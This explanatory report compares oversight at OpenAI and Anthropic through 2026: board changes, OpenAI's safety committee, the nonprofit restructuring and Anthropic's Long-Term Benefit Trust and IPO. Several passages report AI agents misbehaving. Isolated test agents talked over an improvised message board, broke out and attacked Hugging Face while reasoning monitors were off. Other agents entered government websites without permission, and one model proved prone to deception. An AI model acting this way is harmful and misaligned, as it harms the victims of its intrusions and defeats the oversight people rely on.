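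These vacancies made the November vote possible. D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner, a majority of the six-member board, voted to dismiss Altman. On a board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote, from Hoffman, Hurd, Zilis or a successor. They might have found one, but they would also have had to hide their plans from more people, some of whom might have warned Altman.

The empty seats lowered the number of votes needed for a drastic decision and made each remaining vote more important. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. Three days after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

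### The dismissal and the new board

The directors who dismissed Altman said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public few details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following the staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, though exactly what happened is still disputed.

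No procedure existed for choosing a board in these circumstances, so the outgoing directors and Altman's side negotiated its membership over a few days. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted the review. The three directors then chose the rest of the board, and in March 2024 they reappointed Altman to it.

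| When | Left the board | Joined the board | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 2023 | Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd | | 6 |
| November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley | Taylor, Summers | 3 |
| March 2024 | | Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | 7 |
| June 2024 | | Paul Nakasone | 8 |
| August 2024 | | Zico Kolter | 9 |
| January 2025 | | Adebayo Ogunlesi | 10 |
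| During 2025 | Simo, to become an OpenAI executive | | 9 |
| November 2025 | Summers | | 8 |
| July 2026 | | David Vélez, Robin Vince | 10 |
| September 2026 | | Paul Christiano | 11 |

Apart from Altman, only D'Angelo joined the board before Altman became chief executive. The other nine directors joined afterward, which makes them co-opted in the usual sense of the term. They include Kolter and Christiano, whom outsiders most often treat as independent, so the "co-opted" label is only a rough guide to a director's loyalties.

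The board had the same legal power over the chief executive after the November 2023 crisis as before it, but everyone had now seen it dismiss Altman and seen the dismissal reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues are sceptical of untested powers to stop things. OpenAI's directors tested theirs and found that it had little effect if the staff would follow the man they had dismissed. Any later director who thought of voting against Altman would have had to consider this, so it is hard to tell how much of the board's later behaviour came from its new members and how much from the memory of the crisis.

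### A safety committee without the chief executive

OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, who was also OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees also had seats, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

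Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had worked together on controlling future AI systems, had both left OpenAI that month. Leike complained that the company had neglected safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) wrote that, after such criticism, Altman's role in overseeing safety could come under scrutiny.

Nakasone, a retired general with experience in cybersecurity, joined the committee in June. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI systems robust, joined in August. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

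Altman, Taylor and the five employees on the safety committee left it in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it would become an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

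OpenAI changed the committee's members and its powers at the same time. If the committee became stricter afterwards, Altman's departure cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier committee had no authority to delay anything. That committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model OpenAI began releasing on 12 September, three days before the board resolution granting the new powers.

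The role of those powers in an ordinary release is less clear. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees these decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore seems to be a body that steps in when it sees a problem.

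In 2025 OpenAI promised California a contract giving its safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the committee must approve a model before release, a deadlock holds the model up, whereas if it only has a right to step in, a deadlock lets the release go ahead. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution, so outsiders cannot tell which right the committee has.

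### What California and Delaware required

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets held in the state, had the authority to object. So did Delaware's, who represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan and instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*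 (2025).

The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them, according to Delaware's statement of 28 October 2025 and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted that the power to remove was not exclusive. Someone else might therefore remove a director, but only the foundation could choose the replacement.

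On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they may weigh profit. Not For Private Gain regarded this as a loss, because under the old structure the mission came first in every decision and the nonprofit controlled the management of the business.

The safety committee stayed with the foundation. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This wording is stronger than that of the 2024 announcement, in which the committee shared the power to delay releases with the full board. The memorandum describes the power to require these precautions as one the committee already had.

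The chair of the safety committee must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Without that access, a director who became independent of the company would know less about it. The memorandum named Kolter as the first chair.

The attorneys general also required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware's statement describes the same rule as a minimum of two such directors, including the committee's chair. The rule sets no upper limit, so OpenAI could have separated the boards completely.

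A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, some of it from the company's chief compliance officer.

The memorandum protects the committee's powers better than its membership. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before replacing a member. Apart from the rule on the chair, the memorandum does not specify who may serve, for how long, or on what grounds a member can lose the seat. The foundation's directors still choose their own colleagues, so they could replace the strictest member with a more lenient one without changing the agreement.

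### Counting the overlap

When the restructuring took effect, the foundation had nine directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Summers resigned from both boards the following month, leaving seven of the foundation's eight remaining directors on both. By September 2026, nine of its eleven directors sat on both.

The overlap weakens the foundation's main power. Its board can dismiss the company's directors, but most of them also sit on that board. If the foundation's board had to decide whether the company had behaved recklessly, nine of its eleven members would be judging a company they also helped to run. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement offered stronger protections than the earlier proposals. She also said that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential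 for profits". CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would preserve the foundation's independence and got no reply.

An advantage of shared directors is that they attend the company's board meetings, so they learn about its plans early and can question managers directly. A completely separate foundation board might hear of a dangerous model only when management chose to mention it. But OpenAI can give a director this information without giving him a vote in the company, as it has done by giving Kolter observer rights.

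Some directors were also tied to the business through their investments. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, lists several deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders had a stake. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, and D'Angelo had been on the safety committee since its creation. His stake does not prove that he judged any model leniently, but it does mean that he could gain from OpenAI's growth in ways unrelated to his seat.

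### Two bankers and a safety researcher

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join both boards. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince is chief executive of BNY, an American bank. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Taylor said that the pair's experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

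The appointments increased the overlap, since Kolter went from being one of eight foundation directors to one of ten. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), both new directors' banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website, which the coalition thought might create conflicts of interest.

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The directors who joined that day had no part in those events, but the timing was awkward because the foundation had used its first new appointments since the restructuring to recruit financiers. It had still not filled the seat that the attorneys general wanted for a second independent director.

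It filled that seat on 9 September with Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government's AI testing centre. He was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

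According to the OpenAI Foundation, he kept his government post as a senior adviser but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in testing any model. OpenAI's committee therefore gained an expert evaluator whom the government can no longer use to test models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

Christiano (2026) explained his decision to accept in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months, perhaps only after several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than in nearly a decade before it.

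Christiano also worries that companies, by rewarding AI agents for success at tasks, might teach some of them to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility. If developers build AI far more capable than people before they have better alignment methods, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

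He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

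#### A late appointment or a strong one

*OpenAI Report Card* gave the foundation a grade for meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and said that OpenAI had done the bare minimum "at the last minute". It suggested that the appointment was a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack.

"Last minute" is an exaggeration, because the late October deadline was still about seven weeks away (six, according to the report card). But OpenAI had used more than ten of its twelve months, and had filled two other seats in that time.

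OpenAI presented Christiano's appointment as a way to strengthen its oversight. The foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Taylor cited Christiano's technical judgement and experience in government. The foundation also linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was voluntary.

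The critics have the stronger argument about numbers, but OpenAI has the stronger argument about the choice of Christiano. Shortly before the announcement, Not For Private Gain had called for a director with expertise in overseeing the company, including on safety and security. Christiano fits that description well. A foundation that wanted only to satisfy the rule could have appointed a hospital administrator or another banker and kept that person off the company's board.

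Christiano's influence depends more on the committee than on the board. If the four members from 2024 all remain, he is one of five, and two of the five, he and Kolter, now have no seat on the company's board. That is a much higher proportion than the board's two in eleven. But the other three, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sit on both boards and can outvote them. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions should make their company seats harmless, but it would be tested only if a delay was expensive and the evidence of danger was uncertain.

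### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, the committee had also delayed models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

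The committee can therefore delay models, at least when management does not resist. Kolter's account leaves out which models it delayed, for how long and on what grounds. The delays came before Christiano joined. They could have happened at any time between the autumn of 2024 and the trial, so all of them may predate 2026.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The next challenge involved models that OpenAI had not released. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports and other published accounts. From May, AI agents supposed to work in isolation had been communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company fixed the fault and resumed the tests on 7 July.

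Around 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running during these tests.

Employees made all the decisions in this account. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, which is the committee's clearest public task of 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee's members heard about the message board in May, the warning in June or the crash in July. If they did, they share responsibility for letting the tests resume. Otherwise, their right to oversee model development was of little use, because nobody told them what was going wrong.

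The incident also exposed a weakness in the committee's power to delay releases, because these models did their damage during testing, before the committee would normally have had a release to delay. The committee also has authority over safety practices during development and can demand precautions then, but to use that authority, part-time directors would have to follow work that changes daily. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them.

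Taylor's evidence at the trial did little to reassure the critics. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and the nonprofit does not need its own laboratory to supervise the company's. But Taylor chairs both boards, and in describing the nonprofit's work he left out its most important duty under the agreement with the attorneys general.

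#### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run while it improved its safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

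By then OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition complained that OpenAI was supposed to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it was devising the safeguards as it went along. OpenAI's announcement of the August pause does not mention the safety committee.

Another pause followed in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

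On 28 September it emerged that OpenAI was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model did poorly in alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. He credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

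Jain is an employee, and Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. On the public evidence, management shelved the model. Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, but nothing published shows that he or the committee had any part in the decision. OpenAI had paused training in August, before he arrived, so it was already becoming more cautious.

The committee may still have been active. Corporate announcements use "we", which can obscure who made a decision, and OpenAI never announced the requests for information that caused most of the delays Kolter described. Managers may also have withdrawn a model because they expected the committee to reject it. The committee would then have influenced the outcome without a vote, and a public list of its interventions would omit its most useful work. But there would be the same lack of public evidence if management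 seldom consulted the committee. Christiano himself asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard the committee's contribution to the pauses is unproven.

OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing trade secrets. It must report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to disclose when the committee had delayed or halted releases, when the committee learned of each incident and how many staff it had.

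#### An appeal from inside, and a subpoena

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the safety committee and two other internal bodies to complain about management the week after OpenAI dismissed them from their jobs in safety and alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with independent experts, and that safety depended on the freedom to do both.

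Their account gives one side of an employment dispute, but it matters to the committee because part-time directors depend on employees to tell them what management has overlooked. If staff became afraid to speak, the committee could understand less about the company even if its membership and formal powers stayed the same. The three addressed the committee as a body responsible for safety. It is unclear whether its members took any action.

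Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that the Department of Justice in Delaware, which had approved the restructuring, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena following the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general had announced an investigation of the incident in September. Neither investigation is a finding that OpenAI broke its commitments. But investigators can subpoena documents that critics cannot obtain, and the committee's minutes from May to July would be a good place to start.

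## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to 2026

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders, can choose most of the directors of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The trustees have no seats on Anthropic's board and own no shares in the company, whereas most directors of OpenAI's foundation also help to run the company they supervise. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of directors the trustees could elect rose from one to four, and four of the five original trustees left.

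### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust began in 2021 as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for an early investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic spent the intervening time looking for flaws in the legal design. It announced the finished trust in September 2023.

The announcement began by describing an ordinary company, where shareholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them, and where the company often pays directors in shares. This gives directors reasons to put shareholders' money first. Anthropic thought this a poor arrangement for a technology that might greatly harm or benefit people who never deal with the company. Because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, its directors could already legally weigh the public interest against profit, but they had little incentive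 to do so. The trust gives them one, because a director who wants to keep the seat has to satisfy the trustees.

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. Since September 2026 it has consisted of a single share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Class T has no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board.

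Anthropic introduced the trust's power to elect directors in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that it would start by electing one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and it suspected that young companies work best with few people to consult. The board later grew to seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

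The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from the company's charter, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

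None of this lets the trustees stop a product themselves. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and the trust to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone.

Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and elect new trustees by majority vote. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees must now consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, and must notify the board's nominating committee in advance.

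Annual terms make it easier for the trustees to replace each other. Short terms often make a body easier for outsiders to change, but nobody outside the Trust has a vote. Morley and colleagues present the annual terms as a way to have trustees frequently re-evaluated by their peers, which should help with a trustee who does no work. The terms also let a majority drop a trustee who dissents or falls out with them, within a year and without alleging misconduct, though there is no public sign that this has happened.

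### The trustees since 2023

| When | Left the trust | Joined the trust | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny | | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano | | 3 |
| June 2025 | | Richard Fontaine | 4 |
| January 2026 | Bahl, Robinson | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 3 |
| July 2026 | | Ben Bernanke | 4 |
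| August 2026 | Cuéllar | | 3 |
| October 2026 | | Christopher Stubbs | 4 |

Only Shah, the chair, remains from the founding trustees. Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left to avoid conflicts with its policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the terms of Bahl and Robinson, who had both served since the beginning, had ended.

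The trust has five seats but has not filled all of them since December 2023. It has fallen to three trustees three times, once for more than a year. Because a majority of trustees elects new ones, two people could have chosen the next trustee during those periods.

#### The missing specialist

In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first five trustees covered these fields. Christiano was a leading researcher on AI safety, and Matheny ran RAND, which works on policy and national security. Bahl and Shah ran organisations that deliver health and anti-poverty programmes. Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement.

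The trustees in October 2026 cover three of the four fields. Shah still runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

Stubbs comes closest to AI safety. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can answer the same question differently each time. This is a reliability problem, very different from Christiano's subject, alignment. The trust has therefore had no alignment specialist since April 2024, although the share filing still lists AI safety first among the trust's intended fields of expertise.

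The gap may matter less than it seems. The trustees mainly choose directors, and experience running large institutions helps with that. They can ask the company for expert help. People who know AI safety well also tend to have competing commitments. Christiano, for example, later joined OpenAI's board.

But the trustees also advise Anthropic on the risks of AI, and they need to be able to tell whether a potential director understands those risks. The lack of a specialist among the trustees would be less worrying if they had put one on the board, but none of their three appointees in office in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

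The reasons Anthropic has given for new trustees have changed too. In 2023, its examples of the trust's work were ensuring that managers checked future models for catastrophic risks and protected them from theft by hostile states. When Cuéllar joined, Shah stressed AI's role in geopolitical competition. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, its president, Daniela Amodei, spoke of AI's effects on workforces and economies. People write such statements to flatter the newcomer, so they are weak evidence of what the trustees discuss. Still, the appointments fit the conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

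### Cuéllar's move to the company

Cuéllar joined the trust on 21 January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive. He had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). He would manage relations with the US government, which were badly strained after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

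Anthropic says that trustees hold none of its equity and are independent of its managers and investors. Both conditions apply only while a trustee is serving, so Cuéllar did not breach them when he gave up his seat to take the job. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the account by Morley and colleagues mentions a waiting period before a trustee may join the company. The trust agreement, which was not public when he moved, might have contained one.

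#### The case for concern

The trust announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, 26 days before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job. Companies usually take longer than that to recruit a senior executive. Cuéllar may therefore have been discussing the job with management while he was helping to choose another trustee, unless he stood aside. He also had a say in electing the directors who supervised his future boss.

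The move might affect the other trustees even if Cuéllar did nothing wrong. They have now seen that a seat on the trust can lead to a senior post at the company, and executives at such companies usually receive shares. *Both eyes open* described the same incentive for regulators who hope to work in the industry they regulate. Denying trustees a financial stake while they serve does little to reduce the influence of a stake they hope to acquire afterwards.

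Anthropic's management also gained a colleague who knew how the trustees assessed management. The trust dropped to three members less than three months before the company filed to go public.

#### The case that it was harmless

The January announcement included Cuéllar's plan to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University, where he would lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, so he does not seem to have joined the trust in search of a job. By the summer, Anthropic was in serious trouble with the government, and Cuéllar, a former judge who had served three presidential administrations, was an obvious person to ask for help.

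He could have done the company few favours as a trustee, because he was one of three until July and then one of four, and could decide nothing alone. His new job is to deal with governments and does not involve judging whether a model is safe. He also left the trust before he started the job, which avoided the worse conflict of holding both roles at once.

These points mostly dispel the suspicion that Cuéllar himself was compromised, but they do less to address concerns about the example his move set for the other trustees. A record of when the talks began, and of any decisions he sat out, would settle much of the remaining suspicion about him.

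Stubbs had a milder tie to Anthropic. As an adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he had helped it secure access to AI models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Harvard announced that he was leaving that role on 1 October, and he had given it up by the time he joined the trust 20 days later, so he was not buying from Anthropic and overseeing it at the same time. He had negotiated for a customer rather than worked for the supplier, and the experience may have taught him something useful about the product.

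### One empty seat on the board

The trust has a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trustees, resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in the trust's seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

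Suppose the board has to decide whether to delay a valuable model, and the directors split according to who elected them. If all seven seats are filled, the directors elected by the trust win four to three. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote is tied at three to three. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have the model released.

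A single resignation would have reversed the decision, even though the trust kept its right to elect a majority. The trust's three directors would then have had to persuade Razavi or one of the Amodeis to support the delay.

A vote on dismissing Dario Amodei would go slightly differently. His conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking the tie, but a motion normally fails without a majority, so he would keep his job at three to three. Four directors elected by the trust could dismiss him on their own. If he had to sit out the vote altogether, three to two would be enough. Empty seats made it easier to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, but an empty seat at Anthropic makes dismissal harder because it belongs to the group most likely to want him gone.

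This is the worst case for the trust. Directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them, and a chief executive who has often warned about AI might well vote for the delay. But such a split is most likely when commercial and public interests conflict sharply, and Anthropic created the trust for those rare occasions.

The seat was still empty on 27 October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, and there is no public sign that the trust has filled it since. The company did not impose the vacancy, because the trustees choose the replacement. They may have been taking care over the choice, but they were also two members short for most of the time since May. The three remaining trustees, all busy people, had to find two new trustees and a director while the company was preparing to go public.

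### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. When the sale closed the next day, the company and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The trust kept its right to elect four directors, but the founders gained firm control over nearly all other shareholder decisions.

The first reports of this plan appeared in August. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described it as a way to protect the company's leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. The result was a single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including the public, split the other 49.9%.

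In the general vote, stockholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the company went public, holders of common stock elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock elected Razavi. The founders can now fill all three seats. If they replaced Razavi with someone closer to them, the directors chosen by the trust would lose the person most likely to give them a fourth vote when one of their own seats was empty.

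The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The power ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

Large investors gained little say. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, according to Zinner, but their class of shares has no vote on general matters. Both also have business contracts with Anthropic, which may give them another kind of influence.

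#### The board after the founders

Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms of this kind were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers. (The evidence on how they affect companies comes later.)

The trust would already be an obstacle to a hostile buyer, who would control only three of the seven seats even after winning every vote of the public shareholders. The staggered terms would matter more if the trust had also lost its special share, a possibility Anthropic has planned for. If it still had that share, the trust would be the strongest force on the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the trustees' choices of successors may matter more in ten years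 than they do now.

#### An executive on the nominating committee

A company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange normally needs an independent committee to nominate directors. "Controlled companies", in which one holder can elect most of the board, are exempt. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

This result is odd because the committee is a check on the trust. It receives notice before the trustees appoint a new trustee. It also has a say over one of the trust's four directors, whom Anthropic calls the "designated" director. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the committee can withhold approval and put the question to a vote of the company's employees. The trust's power over the board is thus the legal reason the company's president can help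 challenge one of the trust's choices.

The trust can fill three of its seats as it likes, but its candidate for the fourth must satisfy either the committee or the employees. The founders cannot use this procedure to install their own candidate. But if the employees kept rejecting the trust's nominees, the seat would presumably stay empty, leaving three directors on each side.

The employees' vote is hard to predict. They work for the executives and many own shares, but people often join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and employees know more about its models than any trustee. They might side with the trust in a dispute about safety.

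#### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Hastings was the board's lead independent director. The trust, rather than the founders, had elected all three.

The trustees could therefore replace the whole committee if they thought it too lenient, subject to the special rule if either man holds the designated seat. Anthropic's committee has no AI specialists, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has two, Kolter and Christiano. When Narasimhan joined the board, Daniela Amodei pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He does know what it is like to hold back a profitable product until the safety evidence is good enough, although in his industry a regulator can require it.

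### Who can overrule the trustees

Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the trustees could agree changes to the trust with the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

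Longterm Wiki, a database whose entries are partly checked by AI, gives figures from an older version of the charter. From November 2025, amending the provisions on the trust required 85% of the voting power, or a vote that depended partly on the founders' shares. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter and share classes, so 85% may no longer be the threshold.

By early October 2026 the charter no longer gave shareholders an obvious way to override the trust. According to loops, it allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

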